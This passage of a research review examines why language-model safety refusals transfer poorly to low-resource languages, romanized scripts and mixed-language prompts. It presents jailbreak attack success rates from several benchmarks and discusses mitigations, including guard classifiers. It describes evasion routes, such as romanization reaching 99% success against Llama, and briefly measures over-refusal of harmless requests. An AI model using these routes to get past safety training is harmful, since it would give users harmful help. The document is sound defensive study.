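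Some of the apparent action failures may be failures to write the language. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests in Qwen, but 52.1% of all harmful requests were flagged and not refused. The automated judge counted garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, and native speakers who reviewed outputs for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that Qwen2.5 often corrupted the Amharic script. A large share of those replies may therefore have been useless rather than harmful.

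### A weak link to the English direction

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* seems to contradict the finding that harm stays detectable. It compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English refusal direction appears in each language:

$$R_\ell = 100\times\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the difference between average activations for unsafe and safe requests in English, and $r_\ell$ is the same difference in the other language. Neither is scaled to length one. A value of 100% would mean that unsafe and safe requests in the other language are, on average, as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative value means that unsafe requests score lower than safe ones along that direction. The table gives the results at layer 16 for directly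 translated requests.

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |

Every value is below 10% except for Swahili in Llama. Native speakers also rewrote the requests to suit local culture, but this made little difference. For example, Swahili in Llama scored 27.7% with the rewritten requests, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main problem.

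The retained percentage equals the cosine similarity of the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. In the invented Swahili example, the difference between the groups is (3, 3), compared with (6, 8) in English. The retained component is $(18+24)/100$, or 42%, even though the cosine similarity is 0.99 and the requests are perfectly separable. A model can therefore lose more than half of the English signal by this measure without becoming any worse at recognising harm.

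In the African languages, the models' activations did differ between unsafe and safe requests, but mostly not along the English direction. The cosine similarities with the English direction were mostly between −0.15 and 0.15. The published figures imply that the differences were also shorter, at roughly 30% to 60% of their length in English.

A direction can have a high AUC despite a low cosine similarity. Suppose the English direction is (1, 0) and the difference between the two groups' averages in Hausa is (1, 10). The cosine similarity is only about 0.1, but if every score along the first axis is within 0.2 of its group's average, the English direction still separates the groups perfectly.

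Negative values are harder to reconcile, because a high AUC is very unlikely along a direction where harmful requests score lower on average. But Aziz and colleagues used different requests, a direction pooled from ten languages, and layer 10 in Llama instead of 16. The shift between layers for Bashkir and Tajik shows that the choice of layer alone can matter a great deal. Neither study ran both measures on the same requests at every layer, which would settle the question.

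The African study also didn't include a well-protected language such as German for comparison. Results from Sarvam-30B provide a rough baseline. Kompella and Mahajan report harmfulness differences of length 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. With a cosine similarity of 0.90, these lengths imply that the Indian languages retained about 53% to 60% of the English signal. The much lower figures for the African languages probably reflect a real disconnection from English, at least at layer 16.

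Disconnection from the English direction doesn't establish which kind of failure occurs. A classifier trained on English activations gave Swahili requests in Mistral fairly high probabilities of being unsafe, despite the negative value in the table. In one case Mistral also gave a coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request, which suggests that it understood the request. The study interprets such cases as action failures, but it only measured the activations and didn't change them to see whether refusals returned.

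### Shared recognition and language-specific refusal

The studies may disagree partly because they examined different layers. In Sarvam-30B, a simple classifier could identify the language of a request from the activations with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, only 40% at layer 11, and 96% at layer 18, the last. Activations for different languages therefore look most alike in the middle layers, which is also where Kompella and Mahajan found the shared harmfulness direction.

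The change in activations that accompanied an actual refusal was largest in the last layers and nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and the experts most associated with harm differed more between languages at later layers. The Jaccard overlap between the top ten for English and the top ten for an Indian language averaged 0.43 at layer 11 and 0.03 at layer 18. The model seems to recognise harm similarly across languages and then produce refusals in a more language-specific way, so an action failure could occur between the two steps. This pattern may be clearer in Sarvam-30B than in most models, because it reasons mainly in English before replying.

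Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found a similar division in some models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, they picked the five features at each layer that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a safe one. They did this in eight languages, including English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi.

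These features predicted the models' behaviour best in the last third of the layers. Languages shared the most features in the middle third in Llama and Gemma, but in the last third in Qwen. The other studies computed harmfulness directions by sorting *requests*, but Upadhyaya and Sikdar sorted cases by whether the model's *answer* was harmful. Their late signals are therefore closer to the decision to refuse than to the recognition of harm, which is consistent with the results from Sarvam-30B.

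The researchers also found that safety features can be entangled with the features that mark which language a text is in. In one experiment, they replaced harm-related Vietnamese features with Chinese ones and switched off the Vietnamese features associated with safe answers. Llama, whose Vietnamese and Chinese features had little in common, kept writing in Vietnamese. In Qwen, where they were very similar, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The number of harmful answers fell slightly in both models. The entanglement may help explain why training on refusals in one language sometimes makes a model reply in the wrong language, as happened in the RefusEU experiments.

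### The same language in different models

The strongest evidence about the predictors comes from comparing one language across models. The table shows how many harmful requests the models refused in Aziz and colleagues' tests, with refusals of harmless requests in brackets.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% (0.4%) | 92.7% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2.0%) |
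| Persian | 67.0% (2.0%) | 68.0% (0.8%) | 92.3% (1.6%) |
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) | 86.2% (1.0%) |
| Sinhala | 41.4% (11.6%) | 40.9% (4.8%) | 67.0% (5.8%) |
| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 20.8% (9.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) | 72.7% (14.4%) |

The gap between English and Swahili is 67 percentage points in Qwen, 54 in Llama and 12 in Gemma, and the English signal retained in Swahili ranged from −7.4% to 27.3% across models. Linguistic distance alone can't explain either difference, because the requests were identical and Swahili is equally distant from English for all three models.

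The order of languages by refusal rate differs between Qwen and Gemma, which linguistic distance alone would not explain even if Gemma were safer in every language. Qwen refused far more harmful requests in Sinhala than in Swahili, while Gemma did the opposite. A second automated judge found the same reversal for harmful requests. However, it also counted many more refusals of harmless Sinhala requests in Qwen, so Qwen's advantage in Sinhala may be largely over-refusal.

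A language's script and its share of Common Crawl are also the same for every model, so neither alone can explain these differences. The models differ in their actual pretraining text, safety data and tokenizers, so the amount of Swahili in each model's pretraining text, its safety-data coverage and its subword overlap all remain possible explanations.

Linguistic distance could still matter in combination with these factors. Llama refused harmful requests less often in Japanese (57.0%) and Korean (50.5%) than in Persian. This looks like an effect of distance, since Persian is Indo-European, like English, and has less web text than Japanese. But the pattern may come from the scoring, because a different automated judge put Llama's refusal rates at about 95% in both Japanese and Korean.

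Tajik and Persian allow a cleaner comparison because they are largely mutually intelligible and so almost equally distant from English. Qwen2.5 7B refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian, while the larger Qwen2.5 14B answered 92.0% of harmful requests in Tajik. The tests used different models and judges, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Tajik has much less text than Persian and uses Cyrillic instead of Arabic script, so data share, script or vocabulary overlap could each be responsible.

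Qwen2.5 14B answered only 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, which is written in Cyrillic, so the script alone is not the problem. Belarusian has more resources than Tajik and is closely related to Russian, which also uses Cyrillic and has abundant text. Tajik can benefit less from Persian in this way because the two languages share few written word pieces. Refusal may therefore depend on a language's connection to any well-protected language, which its distance from English does not capture.

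Feature sharing didn't closely follow relatedness or script either. In Qwen's late layers, Upadhyaya and Sikdar found a similarity of 0.68 between the harm features of Arabic and Russian, which are unrelated and use different scripts. English had a similarity of at most 0.25 with any other language, including German. Translation may contribute to English's low similarity, since the requests in the other seven languages were all translated from English.

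In the recalibration experiments, Aziz and colleagues also tested transfer between six low-resource languages by calibrating the classifier with examples from one language and testing it on the others. On the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, Gemma averaged 0.912 when the calibration and test languages were the same and 0.908 when they differed. Llama's average fell from 0.804 to 0.628. They found no consistent advantage for languages from the same family or with the same script, and results between Swahili and Yoruba, the only pair from the Niger-Congo family, varied considerably by model. Six languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect of relatedness.

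## Experiments that change the script or mix languages

Persian and Tajik differ in both script and amount of text, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A cleaner test changes only the script of a fixed set of requests. Hindi has the same grammar and the same related languages whether it is written in Devanagari or Latin letters, but the script changes the sequence of tokens, the number of tokens per word, and how many of those tokens also occur in English text. If a model refuses a request in Devanagari but not in Latin letters, the structural distance between Hindi and English can't explain the difference.

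If sharing a script and tokens with English helps English safety training carry over, it should carry over better to Hindi that has been romanized (written in Latin letters). Romanized Hindi uses the same alphabet as English and shares more tokens with it.

Romanization is an imperfect test of script because it also changes the amount of training data. Models were probably trained on much less Hindi in Latin letters than in Devanagari, and safety data is even less likely to include it. A loss of refusals could therefore come from the rarity of romanized text in training. People do commonly write this way, though. *Script Gap* (2025) reports that 56% of the messages received by one large maternal health organization in India are romanized.

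### Transliteration in ordinary tasks

Researchers had used transliteration (rewriting text in another script) for years to improve performance on ordinary language tasks. Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *Unknown Script*, finetuned six older models on Amharic, which none of them had seen in pretraining. On part-of-speech tagging, English BERT scored an F1 of 0.24 in Amharic's own Ge'ez script and 0.82 in Latin letters. RoBERTa, another English model, scored 0.82 and 0.86. RoBERTa's tokenizer builds its tokens from bytes and can encode any script, so BERT's low score in Ge'ez was probably due to its tokenizer rather than the unfamiliar letters themselves. The models also differed in their pretraining, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the tokenizer. A BERT model for Arabic, which is related to Amharic, did no better than the English one.

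Transliteration can greatly increase subword overlap. In *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that romanizing both Hindi and Urdu raised their overlap from 10.4% to 93.0%. Romanizing Ukrainian raised its overlap with Polish from 11.6% to 41.9%.

The Hindi–Urdu figure is less impressive than it looks. The tokenizer had few Latin tokens, so it broke romanized words into short fragments, and the number of distinct tokens in the sample fell from about 24,700 to 2,400. Any two languages written in the same alphabet will share most of its short fragments, so the high overlap may be partly due to each token carrying less information.

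Adding romanized text to pretraining didn't help the models match Hindi sentences to their Urdu translations. The share matched correctly fell from 52.7% to 50.9%, and the models represented all sentences, including unrelated ones, more alike. The share rose to 70.2% when Liu and colleagues also trained the models to represent each sentence more like its own transliteration than like other sentences. But better matching didn't always improve performance on other tasks.

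In *Breaking the Script Barrier in Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xhelili, Liu and Schütze (2024) applied similar training to a model that covers more than 500 languages, and transfer from English improved by up to 50% on some tasks. But not all of the gain came from reducing the effect of script differences. Retrieval accuracy between English and Maltese rose from 50.4% to 85.6%, although both use the Latin alphabet. The extra training on Maltese text probably helped by itself.

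### Eighteen languages in four forms

*Minionese*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests how changing the script affects safety. It contains 385 harmful requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless one, in 18 languages. Every request appears in four forms: an ordinary machine translation, the same translation in a different script, a mixture of English and the other language, and a translation that has been translated into English and back. The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

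The benchmark sorts the languages into four resource tiers:

- **Tier 1:** English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- **Tier 2:** Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- **Tier 3:** Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
- **Tier 4:** Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese

With ordinary translations, attack success broadly followed the tiers. The average success rate against Llama was about 8% in tier 1 and over 70% in tiers 3 and 4. It reached 97% to 100% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, which all use the Latin alphabet, but was only 15% in Hindi, which uses a different script, so a foreign script evidently isn't what makes ordinary translations unsafe.

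Writing requests in Latin letters greatly raised attack success for several languages with plenty of training text. In Llama, it reached 99% for Korean and Hindi and 97% for Chinese. In Aya, it reached 98% for Korean and 84% for Arabic. The script and overlap explanations predict the opposite, since Latin letters make the requests look more like English.

Rates for mixed-language requests varied least between tiers and were still high in tier 4, such as 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu in Llama. *Minionese* suggests that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language it is reading, but the study didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that the model can identify the task from the English part of the request, even when it handles Yoruba poorly.

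Translating the requests back and forth raised Llama's rate in Hindi from 15% to 48% and Aya's rate in Korean from 14% to 51%. The language and script stayed the same, so none of the four explanations predicts the increase. Repeated translation may have changed some requests so much that they became harmless, and answering those would not be a safety failure.

The study also describes a sharp drop in refusals between tiers 2 and 3:

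| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

These percentages appear to count combinations of language and form in which the model mostly refused, not individual requests. Llama's figures, for example, match 16 of 20, 12 of 16 and 5 of 16 combinations. Counting this way can make a gradual decline look sudden, because a combination switches category as soon as its refusal rate crosses a cutoff. The drop is large in all three models, but it is weaker evidence of a threshold inside the model than the study suggests.

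Swahili fits its resource tier worst. Attacks using ordinary Swahili translations succeeded 96% of the time against Qwen and 95% against Aya, and *Minionese* concludes that resource tier is an imperfect proxy for safety risk. That is true of the paper's tiers, but Swahili makes up only about 0.0095% of Common Crawl, which would put it in the lowest tier under the usual cutoffs. Its high attack success rate is therefore not evidence against data share as a predictor of safety risk.

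### Angles between languages

*Minionese* also compared how the models represent harm in different languages. For each language, the team trained classifiers on the activations for harmful and harmless requests and collected the directions that the classifiers relied on. These directions span a subspace, as two directions on a tabletop span its surface. The angle $\theta$ between the English subspace $V_{\text{en}}$ and the subspace $V_L$ for another language is given by

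$$\cos\theta = \max_{u\in V_{\text{en}},\ v\in V_L} u\cdot v$$

where $u$ and $v$ have length one. It is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. For the top tier it was 40 to 65 degrees, depending on the model, and for the lowest tier 85 to 90 degrees, which means that the subspaces had almost nothing in common.

The classifiers still worked well in tiers 1 to 3, with an AUC of at least 0.85. In Yoruba and Zulu, their late-layer performance was close to chance. These results support the earlier evidence that models often detect harm without refusing, but suggest that in some tier 4 languages models fail to detect it.

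The angles themselves are harder to interpret. Each classifier had a few hundred pairs of examples and thousands of activation values, so many directions could have separated the examples equally well. Two classifiers can therefore point in different directions even if the model represents harm the same way in both languages. In Sarvam-30B, directions calculated from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests were much closer, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and Indian languages, or about 26 degrees. The increase from tier 1 to tier 4 is more informative than any single angle because every language had the same number of examples.

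The classifier and angle results come from ordinary translations, so they don't test the study's claim that romanization makes the model's representation of harm collapse.

### Near-zero and near-total rates

Changing the script gave an attack success rate of 0% for French, Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic in both Aya and Qwen. *Minionese* counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so a confused answer would raise the rate, and a failure to understand the request doesn't obviously explain the result. The automated judge must have labelled nearly all of these replies as refusals, though some could have been statements that the model couldn't understand or help with the text. Refusal rates for the matched harmless requests in the same script would show whether the models refused because the requests were harmful.

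The results for Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic are suspicious for another reason. The study put every language except the Romance ones into Latin letters, and these two already use them. Romanization should have changed little beyond accents, yet Qwen's rate fell from 90% to 0% in Scottish Gaelic and from 75% to 0% in Yoruba. A change of script can't explain that. A fault in the converted text or in the scoring seems more likely, and these zeros shouldn't count as evidence about safety transfer. (French is different, because the study put it into Cyrillic.)

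The rates near 100% are even more doubtful because the scoring rule counts a reply as unsafe when the model misreads the request and writes about something else. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) checked how often this happens. It tested ten open models on 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, each in its usual form and in a rewritten one, and sorted the replies into four groups. The table shows averages across the models.

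| Form of the request | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English in usual spelling | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| English in altered spelling | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Arabic in Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |

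When the models stopped refusing, they mostly wrote off-topic text instead. For any model and rewritten form, at most 4.5% of replies contained specific, usable harmful content, close to the 5.0% maximum for the usual forms. These replies were short, but a follow-up test that allowed longer ones gave a similar result.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. With romanized Hindi, it refused 9% of Bin Safi's requests, so the scoring rule in *Minionese* would give an attack success rate of 91%. But 66% of its replies neither answered nor refused the request. The two studies romanized Hindi differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but confused replies probably account for much of the 99% in *Minionese* too.

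In English, altering the spelling halved the refusal rate, even though the text still used mostly Latin letters. Unfamiliar tokens can evidently disrupt refusals without a foreign language or script.

The models could still recognize some of the meaning. Bin Safi showed each model a rewritten request with four possible meanings and recorded which option it gave the highest probability, without letting it write a reply. Qwen3-4B chose correctly for 78.5% of the romanized Arabic requests but refused only 5% of them. Picking from four options is easier than working out a meaning unaided, so this doesn't show that the model understood the requests in normal use. In a more direct test, models had to convert the request to its usual script and then answer their own conversion. Refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and form, and Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate on romanized Hindi rose from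 34% to 86%.

Larger models may behave differently. Gemma 3 27B refused 74% of the romanized Arabic requests, the most of any model, but it also gave the most on-topic answers (14%) and the most harmful ones (4%). A model that reads romanized text well is more likely both to refuse a harmful request and to answer it.

### Romanized South Asian languages

The results in *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) appear at first to show the opposite effect. The study tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and reported a "jailbreak success rate" of 75.5% in native scripts, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in a mixture of the two. The rate fell in every language, by between 23 points (Tamil) and 43 points (Urdu).

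These figures don't show that romanization makes models safer. The comparison wrapped harmless tasks in adversarial instructions and counted it as a success when the model agreed to do the task. Replies had to follow a fixed format, and malformed ones counted as abstaining. A model confused by romanized Urdu would therefore look safer here, whereas *Minionese* would count the same confusion as a successful attack.

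Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the fall to tokenization rather than to script itself. They base this on correlations of about 0.3 in size, which would account for only about a tenth of the variation. The fall also varied by model, from 64 points in Gemma 2 9B to 9 in GPT-4o and almost nothing in Qwen 1.5 7B.

A third approach is to ask models whether a request is safe. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,049 Bangla prompts in three forms. Six language models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% when the prompts mixed Bangla with another language, and 63.4% in Latin letters. When the models answered the unsafe prompts instead of labelling them, the share of appropriate replies fell from 78.3% in Bangla script to 68.0% in Latin letters. The change of script barely affected Gemma 4 31B, which labelled 47.4% of unsafe prompts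 as safe in Bangla script and 49.1% in Latin letters.

Kabir and colleagues then trained a small classifier on all three forms. It labelled only 0.7% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 0.4% in Latin letters, so Latin letters were no obstacle once the training data covered them. The low error rates themselves are less meaningful, because most of the safe test prompts came from a set of product reviews and the classifier could have separated safe from unsafe prompts partly by subject. Its base model had also been trained on transliterated text.

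### Mixtures of languages

Mixed-language requests offer another way to study relatedness between languages. *Multilingual Blending* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 120 harmful requests in mixtures of two to six languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to at most about 6% of requests in any single language. The rate was 8% to 18% with four languages from one family, and 27% to 31% with languages from several families.

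Some results in Song and colleagues' study don't fit their conclusion that mixing language families weakens safety. A mixture of English, Chinese, Portuguese and Japanese, which covers three families and several scripts, had a rate of 12.5%. English and Chinese had a rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.5% for Dutch and French. The presence of English, or the large amount of text in these languages, may matter more than relatedness. Mixtures of languages with very little text did worse, at 26% to 34%.

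The study's results on morphology are less useful. Mixtures of different word-building types had rates of 32% to 40%, compared with 16% to 33% for a single type, but several of the labels are wrong. The study lists Latvian, which has many case endings, as a language whose words hardly change. It also groups Latvian and Lithuanian with the Slavic languages and places Greek and Irish outside the Indo-European family. An automated toxicity scorer judged the answers after translation into English, which is a rough way to detect harmful instructions.

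Mixing languages doesn't always have a large effect. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested spoken requests, which involve no script. The average refusal rate was 81.5% in single languages and 79.3% when speakers mixed English with another language. Evasive replies, which the study counted separately, rose from 2.0% to 3.7%, so they could account for most of the drop in refusals.

### Separating script from subword overlap

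Natural languages also provide some evidence against script as the main factor. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how often models agreed to fetch a web page for a harmful request. Averaging its results for four commercial models gives 39% in English, 44% in Chinese and 43% in Hindi, but 73% in Igbo and 79% in Haitian Creole. Igbo and Haitian Creole use the Latin alphabet, and most Haitian Creole words come from French, so script and vocabulary overlap would both predict lower rates there than in Chinese. The amount of training text in each language predicts the actual order much better.

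Nawal and colleagues also checked whether scripts that take more bytes per character have larger gaps. They found almost no correlation (−0.16), but with so few languages they could have detected only a very strong one. Romanizing the Hindi and Chinese requests made the models more willing to fetch the page, which again goes against the prediction that a shared alphabet helps.

No published safety study appears to separate the effect of subword overlap from that of script. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes none that varies overlap alone. Romanization changes both, along with the number of tokens per word and how familiar the text is. The experiment with an artificial variant of Newari, discussed earlier, comes closest to separating them.

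The necessary method has been used on ordinary tasks. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini et al., 2025), mentioned earlier, controlled exactly which tokens two languages shared.

Serbian could help with the other half of the problem, the rarity of romanized text. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) notes that Serbian speakers use Cyrillic and Latin letters about equally often in everyday life, so a model's training data probably includes plenty of both. The study compared how models represent ordinary sentences in the two scripts but didn't test refusals. If English safety training carried over equally well to both scripts, that would mean the shared alphabet and the extra overlap with English have little effect. If carryover differed, at least one of them must matter, but the comparison wouldn't show which one.

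## What each explanation implies for mitigation

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Testing a remedy also tests the explanation behind it, because the remedy should do little if the explanation is wrong. The test is imperfect, since a remedy can work for a reason its designers didn't expect.

### More text in pretraining

If a language's share of the training data limits transfer, English safety training should have little effect in that language until the model is trained on more text in it, and should carry over better afterward.

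The change to the training mixture can be small. If a model were trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 was, in the proportions of Common Crawl, about 560 million of them would be in Swahili. Raising Swahili to 0.1% of the mixture would take 5.9 billion tokens and displace less than 0.1% of the other text. The hard part is finding ten times as much good Swahili text, or deciding how often to repeat the existing text.

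Results for Apertus suggest that wide language coverage makes a model easier to train for safety but doesn't make it safe. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, before the new safety training, attacks in Amharic succeeded far more often against Apertus than against Olmo 3, probably because Apertus could write usable Amharic. After the training, they succeeded far less often against Apertus than against Olmo 3. Tiny Aya, also built for many languages, refused only about two thirds of harmful mixed-language requests. Rebalancing the training data without safety training could therefore make a model more dangerous in a language, because it may become able to answer harmful requests before it learns to refuse them.

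Harm recognition does seem to depend on general ability in a language. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from a model's middle-layer activations, using only English, Chinese and Korean examples. They then tested it in Swahili on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Its accuracy followed the curve

$$A_{\text{harm}} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,A_{\text{general}}}\right)$$

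where $A_{\text{general}}$ is the model's score on a Swahili knowledge test and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, so extra ability in Swahili should help most in models that have little of it.

The fit is very close ($R^2 = 0.988$), but a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a handful of models closely. The models also differed mainly in size, not in the amount of Swahili in their training data. The curve is therefore evidence that ability matters, and a developer can raise ability by using a larger model as well as by adding training text.

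### A few languages chosen to cover the rest

If the distance explanation is right, a developer should choose a few training languages that are each close to many others, so that safety training carries over to their relatives. The model should then be clearly safer in languages with a close relative in the training set than in languages without one.

Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried something similar in *CREST* with a guard classifier, a separate model that flags unsafe text so that a product can block it. They translated harmful requests into 100 languages, averaged the activations that each language produced in XLM-R, and sorted the languages into eight groups by similarity. They then trained XLM-R on translated safety data in 13 of the languages, one or two from each group.

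The table shows how the larger version of CREST, with about half a billion parameters, did in 11 languages that were not in its safety training. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The figures are averages over six test sets.

| Test language | Related training language | Script in the training set? | F1 |
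|---|---|---|---|
| English (for comparison) | English itself | yes | 86.3% |
| Javanese | Filipino | yes | 86.3% |
| Slovenian | Czech, Russian | yes | 86.3% |
| Galician | Spanish | yes | 86.1% |
| Marathi | Hindi | yes | 85.6% |
| Georgian | none | no | 85.0% |
| Thai | none | no | 84.7% |
| Sinhala | Hindi | no | 84.0% |
| Afrikaans | German, English | yes | 84.0% |
| Hausa | Arabic (remote) | yes | 83.9% |
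| Pashto | Hindi (remote) | yes | 83.6% |
| Icelandic | German, English | yes | 82.6% |

Transfer to new languages was good, but closeness to a training language doesn't explain the ranking well. Georgian and Thai have neither a relative nor their own script in the training set, yet they scored higher than Afrikaans and Icelandic, which have both. Bansal and Mishra suggest that Icelandic scored lower because its complex word forms break into many tokens, but Georgian also has complex word forms. All 100 languages were in XLM-R's pretraining, so these results don't show how well training transfers to languages absent from its pretraining.

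A smaller experiment gives better evidence that similarity matters. Bansal and Mishra trained one classifier on Hindi and another on Chinese, then tested both on six Indic languages and six East and Southeast Asian languages. The Hindi classifier was 3.6 points better than the Chinese one on the Indic languages and 0.8 points worse on the East and Southeast Asian ones. The match between training and test languages must matter a little, because Hindi being a better training language can't explain this swing of about 4 points. But if the test languages included Hindi and Chinese, some of the swing comes from testing the classifiers in their own training languages.

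The groups come from XLM-R's activations, so languages in the same group don't necessarily match in grammar or descent. Hindi and Kannada are in the same group but belong to unrelated families. Within that group, training on Kannada gave an average F1 of 84.8% across 15 languages, compared with 85.6% for Hindi and 78.0% for Sindhi. Sindhi is related to Hindi but has much less text than Hindi or Kannada, so the ranking fits data share better than relatedness. Sindhi's Arabic-based script may also have contributed.

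Training on safety data in the target language made little difference compared with training on Hindi data. On Assamese, a classifier trained on Assamese scored 84.7% and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9%. On Sindhi, the Hindi classifier did slightly better than one trained on Sindhi (86.1% against 85.6%). For guard classifiers, data in one well-resourced language from the right group may be nearly as good as data in the target language.

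CREST's average scores probably overstate how well it works. HarmBench and some of the other test sets contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. On JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same classifier would get an F1 of 67%. CREST scored 78.1% on that set in English, 71.5% in Hausa and 68.6% in Thai. The drop from English to Thai is much larger than the averages show. The Thai score is also close to what flagging everything would get, but it doesn't prove that CREST flags almost everything, because a classifier with different errors could get the same score.

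Choosing between two labels is also easier than writing a response in Hausa, so a guard classifier's good transfer doesn't mean that refusals by the model it protects would transfer equally well from the same 13 languages.

### Changing the form of the text

If a foreign script or unfamiliar tokens cause the problem, changing the text should help even without further training. In earlier experiments, converting everything to Latin letters usually made models refuse less. Converting text to the script that speakers normally use is more promising, since Bin Safi found that models usually refused more often when a romanized request was converted back to its usual script.

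A developer can also translate each request into English and run an English guard classifier on the translation. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which this method detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. This result doesn't favour the script explanation over the others, because translation changes the language, script, vocabulary and amount of training data at once.

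Translating requests into English before classifying them adds errors. Suppose the translator preserves the harmful meaning of 90% of harmful requests and the English classifier catches 95% of harmful English requests. If the errors are independent and the classifier never flags a mistranslated request, the pipeline catches $0.90\times 0.95$, or about 86%. A multilingual classifier would have to catch more than that in the original language to do better. The translator is likely to be weakest in the same low-resource languages as the model, so any advantage from translation may shrink in the languages where a developer needs it most.

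A new tokenizer is a more expensive remedy because the model has to learn new token representations, usually through more pretraining. Lemofouet and colleagues list fragmented tokens among the likely reasons for poor transfer, especially in languages with complex word forms or rare scripts. To test this fairly, researchers could pretrain two models on the same text with different tokenizers and give both the same English safety data. If fragmentation were the main problem, the model whose tokenizer split Icelandic or Amharic words less often should refuse harmful requests in those languages more reliably.

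### Safety data in the target language

If missing safety data is the cause, the remedy is to write or translate safety examples in every language the model should serve. Each language in the training set should then improve much more than languages outside it. The multi-language training runs described earlier only partly match this prediction, because safety often spread to languages that were left out.

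Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a more puzzling result in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it on MultiJail in ten languages. The table gives attack success rates for six of the ten. The last column shows results for their own method, which the next subsection explains.

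| Language | In the training data? | Before | After DPO | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | yes | 22.2% | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | yes | 12.7% | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Italian | no | 14.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Korean | no | 13.3% | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| Javanese | no | 19.7% | 23.2% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | no | 94.9% | 94.9% | 63.8% |

Safety-data coverage explains why DPO helped in Bengali and not in Swahili, but it doesn't explain the improvement in Italian, which was at least as large in proportion. Script wrongly predicts more improvement in Swahili than in Bengali, since only Swahili uses the same alphabet as English. Linguistic distance doesn't easily explain the improvement in Korean, which is unrelated to all four training languages. Data share fits the results best, because Swahili and Javanese have the least text of the six languages and were the only ones in which DPO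 didn't help.

The Swahili figure, however, includes more than harmful answers, because Qin and colleagues counted any unnatural or irrelevant reply as a successful attack. After self-distillation, such replies accounted for 57.1 percentage points of the 63.8% rate, and unsafe ones for 6.7. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for the model before training or after DPO, but a published example from each consists of the same few Swahili words repeated. DPO on other languages can't teach a model to write Swahili, so if most of the counted replies were nonsense, DPO would hardly change the rate.

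Other studies show how much the scoring matters. For the unmodified Qwen2.5 7B on MultiJail in Swahili, Qin and colleagues report an attack success rate of 99%, whereas Yang and colleagues report 56%. The rates probably differ because the two groups scored nonsensical responses differently, though they may also have used different subsets of the requests.

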